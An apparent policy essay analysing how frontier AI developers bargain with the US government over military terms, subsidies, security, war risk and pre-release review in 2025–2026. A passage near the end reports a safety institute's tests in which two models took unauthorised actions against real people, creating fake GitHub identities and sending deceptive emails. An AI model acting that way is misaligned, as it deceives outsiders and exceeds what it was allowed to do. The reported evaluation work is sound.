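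The economist Raymond Vernon described a similar pattern in *Where Are the Multinationals Headed?* (Vernon, 1993). In industries with only a few large companies, when one American firm opened a factory in a foreign country, its rivals tended to open factories there too. Vernon thought they often did so defensively, because they would fall behind if they stayed at home and the leader's decision proved right. If it proved wrong, they would at least have made the same mistake as the leader. He admitted that the firms might instead have been responding to the same outside event.

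The same doubt applies to the developers. OpenAI signed just after the Pentagon moved against Anthropic, and the Pentagon announced eight classified-network agreements in May, which looks as if the companies were following one another. But Hegseth had already ordered in January that every AI contract include any-lawful-use terms, so each company may have been responding to him. The payoffs in the table also assume that both developers dislike the terms, and a developer with no objection to them faces no dilemma.

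### A supplier the military cannot replace

The government's threat is much weaker if only one developer can do the job. Excluding that developer would also hurt the armed forces, so the developer may reasonably treat q as close to zero. In the numerical example, the government would then have to offer another $0.8 billion in money or protection to get the developer to accept. In the two-developer game, A's payoff of 0 for refusing alone depends on B being able to take over the work. If B's AI isn't good enough, A can refuse and keep most of its 3.

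An irreplaceable developer has less to fear from a designation that would exclude it, but the government has more reason to compel it. An official who can't do without the developer may find a priority order under the Defense Production Act, or even taking possession of the weights, more attractive.

The Pentagon replaced Claude in Maven within months, which suggests that AI developers rarely stay irreplaceable for long. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, should make replacement even easier. But Grogan notes that the leading open reasoning models in early 2026 came mostly from Chinese institutions, which makes them an awkward substitute for the American military. A developer that is briefly ahead therefore has a reason to ask for lasting protection while it still has something the government can't get elsewhere.

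### Stigler on what firms want from the state

The economist George Stigler wrote in his 1971 article *The theory of economic regulation* that the state is "a potential resource or threat to every industry" because it can give or take money and prohibit or compel. He listed four things that an industry may want from the state: subsidies, control over the entry of new competitors, help against substitute products and for complementary ones, and fixed prices.

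Stigler argued that a powerful industry usually prefers control over entry to cash. His example was the American limit on oil imports, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, although $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry. Refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new company that entered refining. Airlines were also protected from new competitors, because their regulator had not approved a single new major carrier since it was created in 1938.

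By the same logic, a frontier developer may most value the part of S that its rivals can't easily get. A grant open to everyone would attract competitors, while a rule that only a few companies can satisfy would keep them out. A developer would also like the state to support complements, such as cheap electricity, and restrict substitutes, such as open-weight models.

Protection also has drawbacks for the firms that receive it. Political decisions admit "powerful outsiders to the industry's councils", as Stigler put it. For AI, these might be generals and members of Congress with opinions about how a model should behave. The largest firms may also benefit less in proportion to their size. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refiners received import rights equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, while the largest received only 3.8%.

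Stigler's claim that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation for their own benefit is too strong. A ProMarket essay on his article's fiftieth anniversary makes this criticism but defends his larger contribution. Stigler himself acknowledged that the state sometimes imposes regulation on an unwilling industry, and gave heavy taxes on whiskey as an example. The any-lawful-use term seems more like the whiskey tax than the oil quota, since Hegseth introduced it and at least one developer fought it.

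His distinction between kinds of benefit still helps to show which protection a government can withdraw. A law that limits entry to a whole industry protects every company already in it, so officials can't easily withdraw it from one developer that has displeased them. But they can cancel a single company's contract, waiver or security arrangement. A developer should therefore value the industry-wide law more, and a government that wants leverage should prefer to give individual favours.

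### Hold-up after the money is spent

After a developer invests to serve one customer, that customer may change the terms. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) illustrates this problem, which economists call hold-up, with a printing press. A publisher agrees to pay the owner of the press $5,500 a day. The press costs $1,500 a day to run, and recovering the investment takes another $4,000, so the owner just breaks even. Once the press is in place, the next-best customer would pay only $3,500. The publisher can therefore find an excuse to cut the price almost to $3,500, and the owner will continue, losing nearly $2,000 a day compared with the original deal.

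A developer with a general-purpose AI model isn't very vulnerable to the government worsening the terms after the developer has invested, because thousands of other customers want the model. A developer that builds a classified data centre or a government-tuned model is much more exposed. Suppose it spends $1 billion on a secure facility that would be worth only $0.3 billion to anyone else. After construction, the government could make the terms up to $0.7 billion worse before the developer would do better to leave.

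Protection can create the same problem without any special building. Suppose a developer accepts state protection worth $0.5 billion and then puts data centres where it could not otherwise defend or insure them. Losing the protection might now cost the developer $2 billion. If the government threatens to withdraw it in the next negotiation, the developer would accept new demands costing almost $2 billion. Protection was the benefit S in the first bargain, and losing it is the penalty P in the second. The government may not need a legal finding to end a favour, as it would for a designation.

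The supplier can do this to the customer too. Klein and colleagues point out that a press owner can demand a higher price if the publisher can't quickly get another press. Even an illegal threat to remove the press can work, because the newspaper will miss its edition long before a court rules. The Pentagon expressed a similar fear about Anthropic. Customers protect themselves by keeping standby suppliers, as the Pentagon does with its multiple AI contracts, or by owning the equipment, which would explain its possible interest in holding weights. A developer can protect itself by keeping enough ordinary customers, and enough security of its own, to survive without federal help.

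### Vernon's obsolescing bargain

Vernon had earlier applied a similar idea to multinational companies in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). According to *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004), the theory begins with a government offering a company generous terms because the company can invest in several countries. Once the company has built a mine, it can't move it, so the government raises taxes, adds conditions and may eventually seize the mine. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain, and the wave of nationalisations in the early 1970s seemed to confirm it.

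Later evidence supported the theory less. Eden and colleagues report that bargains with manufacturers mostly did not obsolesce, particularly in high-technology industries, because governments kept wanting the next product. Foreign carmakers in Mexico gained bargaining power after they arrived, as they built ties to local firms and promised more technology.

A frontier developer resembles both the mine and the carmaker. The weights already on a government network are like the mine, because the developer can't easily take them back. Its next model, which it has yet to hand over, is like the carmaker's new technology. The bargain should therefore hold while the developer stays at the frontier and weaken quickly if it falls behind. A developer that expects to fall behind would be unwise to rely on a promise of protection that the government will no longer have a reason to keep.

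Allies can also make protection harder to withdraw. Chile nationalised two American copper companies in 1971. Kennecott, which had built alliances at home and abroad, recovered nearly the full value of its investments. Anaconda had not built such alliances and got nothing. Useful allies for a developer would be large customers, investors and members of Congress from both parties.

An American developer is in some ways in a worse position than a foreign mining company. According to *Obsolescence of the obsolescing bargain* (Sauvant and Wells, 2021), international agreements now protect foreign investors against renegotiation, but companies generally can't use them against their own government. A developer also can't easily threaten to move its staff, chips and headquarters abroad, especially in wartime. Vernon saw that home governments could become demanding too. His last book used the question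 "What have you done for me lately?", which Eden (2000) repeats in *The realist adjusts the sails* to sum up their attitude.

### Why a wartime promise is hard to trust

Even a sincere government has trouble making a promise a company should believe. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) examines this problem in seventeenth-century England, where kings raised money through "forced loans" and repaid them when they liked. In 1604–05 the Crown borrowed £111,891, nominally for a year, and still owed £20,363 of it at the end of 1609. A ruler can earn trust by building a record of keeping promises, or by accepting rules that prevent him from breaking them. North and Weingast thought a record alone had very seldom been enough.

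After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change its agreements, and Parliament represented many of the Crown's lenders. The king became a safer borrower because he had less power to break his promises, and government borrowing rose more than tenfold in nine years.

War makes a government's promises less reliable, because a ruler who may not survive the year cares less about his reputation in ten years. For example, suppose that keeping its promise to a developer is worth 1 unit a year to the government, starting next year, and that breaking it would bring a one-time gain of 3 units now. If the government values each year at 90% of the year before, future cooperation is worth 9 units, and it keeps its promise. If war reduces that figure to 50%, future cooperation is worth only 1 unit, and it breaks the promise.

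The United States was not fighting for its survival in Iran, so it probably discounted the future much less heavily than this. But officials have shorter horizons than states do, and an official with a few months to win a campaign may care very little about how developers will regard the Pentagon in 2030.

Competition makes a developer want the state's protection, but it can also make that protection less secure, because a government with new suppliers has less reason to keep faith with old ones. North and Weingast note that medieval rulers repudiated their obligations when a second, usually more plentiful, source of money appeared. Edward I of England, for example, confiscated the wealth of the Jews once Italian merchants could lend on a larger scale. Similarly, the Pentagon would have to keep an AI supplier reasonably happy if it had no other, but with eight it could mistreat one and rely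 on the rest.

Sussman and Yafeh's *Constitutions and Commitment*, which shares its main title with the original paper, disputes the English story. They find that the risk premium on British government debt stayed high and even rose for decades after 1688, and that interest rates moved with wars and political instability. This evidence weakens the claim that good institutions quickly produce cheap credit, but not the warning about war. It also suggests that a developer should be cautious even about protection written into a new law.

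In the bargaining model, the developer should multiply S by the probability that the government will keep its promise. If that probability is 50%, the promised $0.5 billion counts as $0.25 billion, and the acceptance threshold rises from 3% to 5.5%. A government that accepts limits on its own power, such as a statute that courts will enforce, can therefore get a developer's agreement more cheaply than one that insists on staying free to change course.

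### Starlink in Ukraine and Iran

Elon Musk's company SpaceX, which owns the satellite internet service Starlink, is a useful test because it has been through most stages of such a bargain. It sent Starlink terminals to Ukraine after Russia's invasion in February 2022. According to Engadget's *SpaceX says it needs US government help funding Starlink satellite internet*, a SpaceX letter suggested that the United States, Poland and others had at least partly funded about 85% of the first 20,000, though many people described the terminals as a gift. SpaceX put its own costs at nearly $20 million a month.

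In September 2022 Ukraine asked for Starlink coverage to attack Russian warships near Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. Elon Musk refused because he feared a nuclear response. He had no military contract at the time (Fortune, 2023), so he was free to refuse and had no Pentagon revenue from the service to lose. In October CNN reported that SpaceX had asked the Pentagon in a letter to take over funding Starlink in Ukraine, which Fortune (2022) put at about half a billion dollars. *Elon Musk retreats from demand for help with funding Starlink in Ukraine* (Barton, 2022) reports that Musk called it "unreasonable" to expect SpaceX to pay indefinitely, then said a day later that he would keep funding the service.

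The Pentagon became a paying customer. It kept the terms secret, although a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office cites a $23 million contract. The Air Force secretary wanted future contracts to say explicitly that the military could use commercial services in war. By paying, the government therefore gained a chance to settle permitted use before the next crisis, much as it later tried to do with the any-lawful-use term.

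The relationship came under strain again in June 2025, when Musk and President Trump fell out in public. Trump threatened to cancel Musk's government contracts, and Musk threatened to withdraw the Dragon spacecraft, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025). The White House then ordered the Defense Department and NASA to examine about $22 billion of SpaceX contracts. People familiar with the order told Reuters, in a report carried by GDN Online, that it was meant to prepare for possible retaliation. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by Political Wire (2025), described it as a search for waste. Officials concluded that they couldn't eliminate most of the contracts because the Pentagon and NASA needed them.

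That is what the bargaining model predicts for a supplier the military can't replace. By 2026 SpaceX could even raise its prices during a war. After American forces used Starshield, its military satellite service, in strikes on Iran, the company raised the monthly fee for terminals in the region from $5,000 to $25,000, according to NV's *Musk could force Ukraine to pay $25,000 a month for Starshield* (2026), which relays reporting by The Atlantic. The Pentagon agreed to pay. SpaceX officials had argued that the Pentagon should pay more for access to the network, according to Jeans's *Pentagon spars with SpaceX over Starlink price hike during Iran war* (2026).

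Starlink is weaker evidence that companies seek protection. In 2022 SpaceX asked for money, but these reports don't show it asking for immunity or favourable rules. In 2025 its safety came from its rockets and satellites rather than from a government promise. AI developers can't count on the same safety. A competitor would need years and many launches to copy Starlink, while the Pentagon replaced Claude within months. Because AI developers are easier to replace, they have more reason than SpaceX to want protection, but they are less able to demand it.

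### China and the duty to assist

Chinese law leaves much less room for this kind of bargaining. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work, and the same article promises state protection to those who do. The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 obliges organisations to accept the lawful requisition of civilian resources, with compensation. Both laws contain some limits, but a Chinese developer would find it hard to publish its objections and sue its defence ministry, as Anthropic did.

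In the bargaining model, q is very high for an open refusal, so a Chinese developer would accept almost any terms even if S were zero. In the two-developer game, a company gains less by accepting first when the law requires its rivals to accept too, although companies can still compete to be the most helpful. A legal duty may also reduce C, since managers can tell unhappy employees that they had no choice.

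How this works in practice is harder to establish. Generous and colleagues assert that Chinese AI companies and the armed forces already have a "tight integration" under a policy of civil-military fusion. The claim is a single sentence in an argument for closer partnerships in the United States, so it is weak evidence of how readily any particular company hands over its best models. Officials also can't tell from a duty to assist what a company could do if it tried harder, and an unwilling developer might comply slowly or badly.

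Obedience doesn't guarantee protection either. In November 2020 Chinese regulators halted the huge share offering of Ant Group, a financial services firm and one of the country's most successful technology companies, shortly after its founder Jack Ma publicly criticised them. This is the problem North and Weingast described. A state with few limits on its power can easily demand a company's help but can't easily convince the company that its favour will last.

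The comparison suggests that American developers' interest in protection comes partly from their freedom to refuse. Because they can refuse, the government has to offer them something or make a threat it may not be able to defend in court. If Congress or the courts gave it a clear power to compel developers, it would need to offer them much less.

### Reasons to keep a distance

The cost of accepting, C, is easy to underestimate because much of it arrives later. Lost foreign sales may be the largest part. A developer with $10 billion of foreign revenue would reach the illustrative cost of $1 billion if it lost a tenth of that revenue. For example, several countries kept the Chinese telecoms company Huawei out of their 5G networks, partly because they feared that Chinese law could force it to help the Chinese government. Huawei denied that it would spy for anyone, but its customers had to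 judge what the state could make it do. Foreign buyers of American AI now have a similar reason to worry, since the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two best models for part of June 2026.

Starlink's customers are unhappy too. *The US space industry will suffer for Ukraine's Starlink outage, experts say* (Tucker, 2026) illustrates the allies' view with a quotation: "We naturally insist that it works if we're paying for it." *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own* (Tucker and Lawrence, 2026) reports that by December, militaries were looking for alternatives because of Musk's limits on the service. This is better evidence that customers avoid an unreliable supplier than that they avoid one close to its government. A developer could lose customers by appearing either too independent of its government or too obedient to it.

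Staff are another constraint, because a frontier developer depends on a fairly small number of researchers whom its rivals would gladly hire. Employee opposition helped push Google out of Project Maven in 2018, but Google signed a Pentagon contract in 2025, so such opposition can fade or be overruled. It probably matters most when a rival offers similar pay and research without the military work. If every frontier developer accepts the same terms, unhappy researchers have fewer places to go, which lowers C for every developer.

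A developer that gives in to a threat shows the government that threats work, and officials may return with a larger demand. Refusing once, even if it hurts the developer, could discourage later threats, but this is only worthwhile if the developer survives the first penalty without serious damage. Anthropic kept growing after its refusal, which may encourage other developers to resist but may also convince the government that it needs a harsher penalty.

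The next president may be suspicious of a developer that looks like his predecessor's favourite, and protection that depends on an executive order can end on inauguration day. A developer can also lose favour without a change of president, as Musk did within a few months of the start of Trump's second term. Suppose protection worth $0.5 billion would build up evenly over ten years, but a new president ends it after two. The developer gets only $0.1 billion, and the threshold for accepting rises from 3% to 7%, nearly as high as if the government had offered no protection.

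## Money, security and physical defence that a state can offer

Military contracts are the easiest to value of the things a government can offer an AI developer, but they are too small to explain much of the largest developers' interest in the government's goodwill.

### Military sales against revenue

Each July 2025 contract had a $200 million ceiling, or $25 million a quarter if spread evenly over two years. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $17 billion from July to September, so the contract would have added about 0.15% to that. The company has also committed to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, and the full $200 million would have covered about 0.02% of it.

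OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion in 2025, according to figures relayed by capefearadvisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. A full $100 million a year from the Pentagon would have reduced that loss by less than 0.5%, even if the work cost nothing to deliver. xAI was much smaller, with revenue of about $107 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to Bloomberg. At that rate, the contract could have been worth nearly a quarter of its annual sales.

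Developers may be thinking of future contracts. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) covers federal contracts that mentioned AI between September 2023 and March 2026. Agencies had committed $7.2 billion, but the contracts' potential value was $91.8 billion, of which the Pentagon accounted for $90.7 billion. Potential value includes orders that officials may never place, and large established contractors hold much of it. If one developer won a tenth of the Pentagon's $90.7 billion, spread over ten years, it would earn about $0.9 billion a year. By comparison, Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is equivalent to $68 billion a year.

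Direct sales therefore explain very little of the motive for the largest developers. The government's attitude can matter more because it affects investors and other customers. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) put the investment at risk from the dispute at 300 times the contract's ceiling. That was a worst case, and Anthropic's later growth suggests that investors lost little. Still, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warns in its share prospectus that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protections.

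### Forms of financial help

Developers have to commit to data centres years before they know what they will earn from them. The state can lower the cost of taking that risk in several ways.

| Form of help | What the state pays | What control it gains | Who bears the loss if the developer fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan guarantee | Nothing at first, then the lender's losses after a default | Loan conditions, and often a claim on the assets | Taxpayers, for the guaranteed part |
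| Tax credit | Tax revenue it gives up | Little beyond the rules for qualifying | Investors and lenders, though taxpayers don't get the credit back |
| Federal land and power | Land, staff time and sometimes work on the grid | Lease terms | Mostly the developer and its lenders |
| Buying shares | Cash, or grants it had already promised | Votes, unless the deal limits them | Taxpayers, alongside other shareholders |
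| Accepting donated shares | Nothing | Votes, unless the deal limits them | Other shareholders, who also paid for the gift |

Suppose a developer borrows $10 billion for a data centre and a federal guarantee cuts its interest rate from 9% to 6%. The developer saves $300 million a year, more than its two-year Pentagon contract could pay in total. If the developer has a 10% chance of defaulting and the lender would recover half the loan, the guarantee costs taxpayers $500 million on average.

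### The November 2025 backstop remark

On November 5, 2025, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told a Wall Street Journal interviewer that the company was looking to banks, private equity and perhaps governments to help finance its chips. Asked what she meant, she spoke of "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing", Tom's Hardware reported. OpenAI had signed agreements that year to invest $1.4 trillion in cloud infrastructure. It later cut its plans to $600 billion by 2030, according to Lapshin in Oninvest.

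Friar retracted the remark that night. Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree* quotes her as saying the word "backstop" had "muddied the point". The next day Altman wrote, "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI data centers", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025). David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, promised "no federal bailout for AI".

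But OpenAI had already asked for other kinds of help. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025) reports that, in an October 27 letter to the White House, the company proposed extending a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, server makers and grid equipment. The credit could be worth $3.5 billion on a $10 billion data centre. In a November 18 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Senator Warren complained that OpenAI had also sought grants or loan guarantees under the Defense Production Act. She thought these could prop up its risky investments in commercial data centres.

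OpenAI had described the loans and guarantees as help for manufacturers, and Altman said the only loan guarantees it had discussed were for American chip factories. That is consistent with his denial, because a guarantee for a chip or transformer maker lowers a developer's costs without guaranteeing the developer's own debt. Taxpayers would still face the same risk, since a factory built to meet demand for AI could fail if that demand disappeared.

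Warren suspected that OpenAI was entangling itself with the government and the economy so that officials would have to rescue it. She offered no direct evidence of this, but the government has rescued a military supplier from a risky civilian project before. In 1971 Lockheed was close to bankruptcy, partly because of a passenger jet whose engine maker had collapsed. Congress guaranteed $250 million of bank loans in a bill that passed the Senate by one vote. Lockheed survived, and the government made a profit on the guarantee fees.

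Sacks argued that AI would need no such rescue, because other frontier developers would take a failed company's place. He is probably right if only one company fails, given how quickly the Pentagon replaced Claude. His argument is weaker if a fall in demand hurts every developer at once.

### Federal land and electricity

Access to federal land is a cheaper form of help. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centres and make suitable federal land available, including land on military bases. The Energy Department chose four of its own sites, among them Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Savannah River in South Carolina. Companies that build there generally pay for construction, so most of the financial risk stays with them and their lenders.

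A government that leases land to a developer gains influence over it, because the developer can't easily move a finished data centre. A federal site may also come with fences and guards. Supplying electricity can shift more of the risk to the public. If a utility builds power lines and plants for a developer that then fails, other customers may have to pay for them.

### Intel and MP Materials

In August 2025 the US government agreed to take 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. About $5.7 billion came from unpaid grants under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking, and the rest from a programme to produce secure chips for the military. The government took no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It received the right to buy another 5% at $20 a share if Intel gave up majority control of its chip manufacturing business.

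*OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (Axios, July 2026) reported that Intel's shares had risen nearly 400%, which would put the government's stake above $40 billion. Chip shares in general had also risen sharply, so the profit doesn't show that officials are good investors.

Existing shareholders may see the deal differently. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) reports that the government has often taken stakes in return for money that was originally meant to come without ownership conditions. A developer that accepts a grant should therefore plan for the hold-up problem, since officials may later ask for shares. By contrast, the nine quantum computing companies that the Commerce Department agreed in May 2026 to give $2.013 billion in grants knew before they took the money that they would have to give shares in exchange (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

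MP Materials, which runs the only large rare-earth mine in the United States, got a more generous deal in July 2025. The Pentagon agreed to invest $400 million for shares and warrants that could give it about 15% of the company, and to lend the company another $150 million. It also guaranteed a price of $110 a kilogram for ten years for neodymium-praseodymium, a material used in strong magnets. That was roughly twice the market price at the time. If the market price were $60, the Pentagon would owe the company $50 for every kilogram.

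The Pentagon became the company's largest shareholder and took on the risk that prices would stay low. In return, it got a supply that doesn't depend on China and a share of the gains if prices rise. A similar deal for an AI developer might set a minimum price for its computing capacity or guarantee a minimum volume of purchases. That could be worth a lot in a price war. According to Nolan, price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, which is three times the ceiling of its Pentagon contract.

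### Proposals for a state stake in an AI developer

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders filed a bill to put 50% of the voting shares of American AI companies into a public fund. Trump said on June 5 that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). Sacks, the former AI adviser, warned against nationalisation and called Sanders's plan a "stupidity tax" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*).

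OpenAI made a smaller offer. By early July it was in very preliminary talks about giving the government a 5% stake, and it hoped other developers would do the same. At OpenAI's $852 billion valuation from earlier in the year, the stake would be worth about $43 billion, more than 200 times the ceiling of its Pentagon contract. Unlike Intel, which received money for its shares, OpenAI would be giving them away at its other shareholders' expense.

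OpenAI says its proposal is meant to let the public share in the gains from AI. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that it looked more like a "political move" to win the administration's favour. The timing supports this view, because the government was then deciding when OpenAI could widely release its most powerful models. But TechSpot reported that Altman had first raised the idea with Trump in 2025, so the delayed release can't have been the original reason. Altman could easily have had both motives.

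A 5% stake would give the government few votes but a financial interest in the releases it was supposed to judge. Sanders's proposed 50% would give it something close to control. According to Axios, even OpenAI's version would probably need an act of Congress. Foreign customers might also object. Quartz suggested that allies could come to distrust American AI companies the way the US government distrusted Huawei.

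### Protection against theft and copying

A developer can pay for guards and good software security, but a hostile intelligence service may also bribe an employee, tamper with equipment before delivery or use software flaws that nobody else knows about. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), a report for the RAND research institute, identified 38 ways to attack a developer's weights and defined five levels of security. It concluded that the highest level, which should stop most attacks by the most capable states, was not yet achievable and would need help from national security agencies.

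Anthropic asked the White House for several kinds of help in March 2025, including classified channels for sharing information about threats, faster security clearances for industry staff and stronger security standards for AI infrastructure. In its AI Action Plan that July, the administration promised to set up a centre for sharing information on AI security threats and to work more closely with developers against hackers and disloyal insiders. The Pentagon also offered threat briefings in contracts signed the same month. So developers got at least some of the information they wanted, though it is hard to tell from outside how useful it has been.

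Vetting also gives the state some control over a developer. A company with a facility clearance has to disclose foreign ownership and get its senior managers cleared, and officials can suspend the clearance. Non-citizens generally can't hold a personal clearance, so frontier developers would have to keep their many foreign researchers away from classified work.

Secure buildings can't prevent distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a better one without taking its weights. The copier opens many accounts, often under false names, asks millions of questions and uses the replies as training data. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It made the accusation in the same week that it refused the Pentagon's terms, which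 shows that a developer can want the state's protection while denying it full access.

OpenAI had also complained to Congress about DeepSeek that month. In April the White House science office promised to share information about large distillation campaigns with American developers and to explore ways to punish the companies responsible. A developer can close suspicious accounts itself, but only the state can use intelligence to trace their owners or restrict the owners' access to American chips. Some scepticism is reasonable, because American developers are in a price war with Chinese competitors, according to Semafor's *OpenAI sales growth slows, unnerving investors ahead of planned IPO* (2026), and would benefit from restrictions on them whether or not the copying threatened national security.

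### Iranian attacks on data centres

On March 1, 2026, early in the war with Iran, Iranian drones struck two of Amazon Web Services' (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A third site, in Bahrain, was damaged when a drone landed nearby, according to a statement from Amazon carried by Fortune (2026). The Uptime Institute, which studies data centre reliability, considered this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

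Two of Amazon's three availability zones in the Emirates went offline. Cloud companies separate these zones so that a fire or flood in one won't stop the others, but an attacker can choose to hit several at once. The outages affected banking and payments (Kahn, 2026), and Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted on March 11.

Iran then threatened other sites. In March the semi-official Tasnim news agency listed regional offices and infrastructure of American technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir, as targets. In April Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened Stargate UAE, a data centre complex in Abu Dhabi intended for OpenAI.

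A developer can't buy missile defences, so it depends on the host government and any allied forces nearby. Those governments have to choose which sites to defend, because a long-range attack drone may cost tens of thousands of dollars and the most advanced interceptors several million each. Data centres compete with air bases, ports and cities for those interceptors. The Emirates had extensive air defences, but two data-centre zones there still lost service. A promise of physical protection is therefore less reliable than it sounds for sites close to an enemy, and developers can do more to protect their data centres by building them further away.

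### War exclusions and state insurance

Commercial property insurance usually excludes war damage. Owners can buy separate war cover, but insurers can cancel it at short notice or raise the price sharply when fighting starts. Insurers also worry about claims from many sites at once, and the March attack damaged three of one company's data centres in a single day.

The wording of a war exclusion can matter a great deal when an attack is less clearly an act of war than a drone strike. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion from its insurers after NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack that the United States and others blamed on Russia. The insurers argued that their war exclusions applied, but a New Jersey appeals court sided with Merck in 2023. Some insurers have since written broader exclusions for cyberattacks by states. A developer whose data centre is sabotaged through its software could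 face the same dispute.

States can insure risks that private companies won't. During the Second World War the US government created the War Damage Corporation, which insured American property against enemy attack. It collected far more in premiums than it paid out, because little fighting reached the American mainland. In March 2026 the government offered up to $20 billion of reinsurance, or insurance for insurers, to keep ships moving through the Gulf. A similar scheme for data centres would be simple to design, but taxpayers would bear the losses from a large attack, and officials could reserve the cover for companies that accepted their terms.

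### Whether military work attracts attacks

Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they targeted the Bahrain site because it handled American military work, according to *Iranian Drone Strikes Disrupt AWS Data Centers in UAE and Bahrain*. The US military does use AWS to run the unclassified version of Claude, as *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* notes, but it didn't disclose whether the attacks affected its operations. Pentagon rules generally keep sensitive data on servers in the United States or on military property, so the damaged buildings are less likely to have held anything important to the war. Iran may have been mistaken or may have wanted a lawful-sounding reason for hitting a civilian company.

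The reason sounds lawful because a civilian building can become a legitimate target when its use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. A data centre that runs targeting software could meet that test, while one that handles only banking and food delivery shouldn't, but an enemy can't easily tell them apart from outside.

Iran also attacked airports, ports and energy sites in the Gulf, so it might have hit large American data centres even if they had no military customers. The Guards' statement is some evidence that military work raises the risk, but we can't estimate by how much from three damaged buildings owned by one company.

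Even a small increase in risk could matter. If military work raised the yearly chance of losing a $10 billion site from 0.1% to 0.3%, the expected loss would grow by $20 million a year, a fifth of the most that the Pentagon contract could pay annually. Ordinary insurance may not cover that loss, so a developer that gives the government access has a new reason to want state protection.

Refusing a government's terms may not do much to protect a developer from attack either. Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's terms three days before the strikes, but American forces were still using Claude against Iran, and an enemy choosing targets would have had little reason to care about the contract dispute.

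## Control over model releases and the shaping of regulation

In 2026 the US government began reviewing frontier models before their release. President Trump signed an executive order on June 2 inviting developers to submit their most capable models, and ten days later the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models it had just released. A developer that clashed with officials now risked losing the right to sell its best model to anyone, a right worth far more than a Pentagon contract.

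### The June 2 order

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers models that are unusually good at hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking wouldn't qualify. Officials must build a classified test of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models cross it and become "covered frontier models". The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which blacklisted Anthropic in March.

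Under Trump's executive order on voluntary federal vetting, developers can ask the government whether a model they are building is likely to qualify. They can then give officials access to it for up to 30 days and help them choose "trusted partners" to receive it early. The order places the 30 days before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, though PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) describes them as coming before public release. J. Benton Heath's Just Security essay, *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, points out that the order sets no limit on how long those partners may have the model to themselves.

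Section 3(c) of Trump's order states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new AI models. Trump had little choice, because a president can't create a licensing system without authority from Congress, and the order cites no statute. Still, *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that the same section creates a government test of whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, which a mandatory system would need.

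Trump had postponed a similar order less than two weeks earlier because he feared it would weaken America's lead. That draft allowed 90 days of access. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) called the cut to 30 days a "minor win" for the industry and its advocates, such as David Sacks. The win may have been more than minor, because if a model leads its rivals for six months, a 90-day wait takes up half of that period and a 30-day wait a sixth.

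### The security case for early review

A model that can find unknown flaws in software is useful to both attackers and defenders. The House Republican Policy Committee warned that such models can also write working exploits and carry out complex operations with little human input. If a bank or water company gets the model a month before the public does, it can fix flaws in its own software before criminals have the same tool.

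Tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in July support the concern. The institute found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute had given them internet access and turned off key safeguards, so ordinary users would be much less likely to see this. But a government reviewer needs to know what a model can do if its safeguards fail.

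Some critics of the order accept early review in principle. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026) compares this review to the controls governments have long placed on other technologies with both civilian and military uses.

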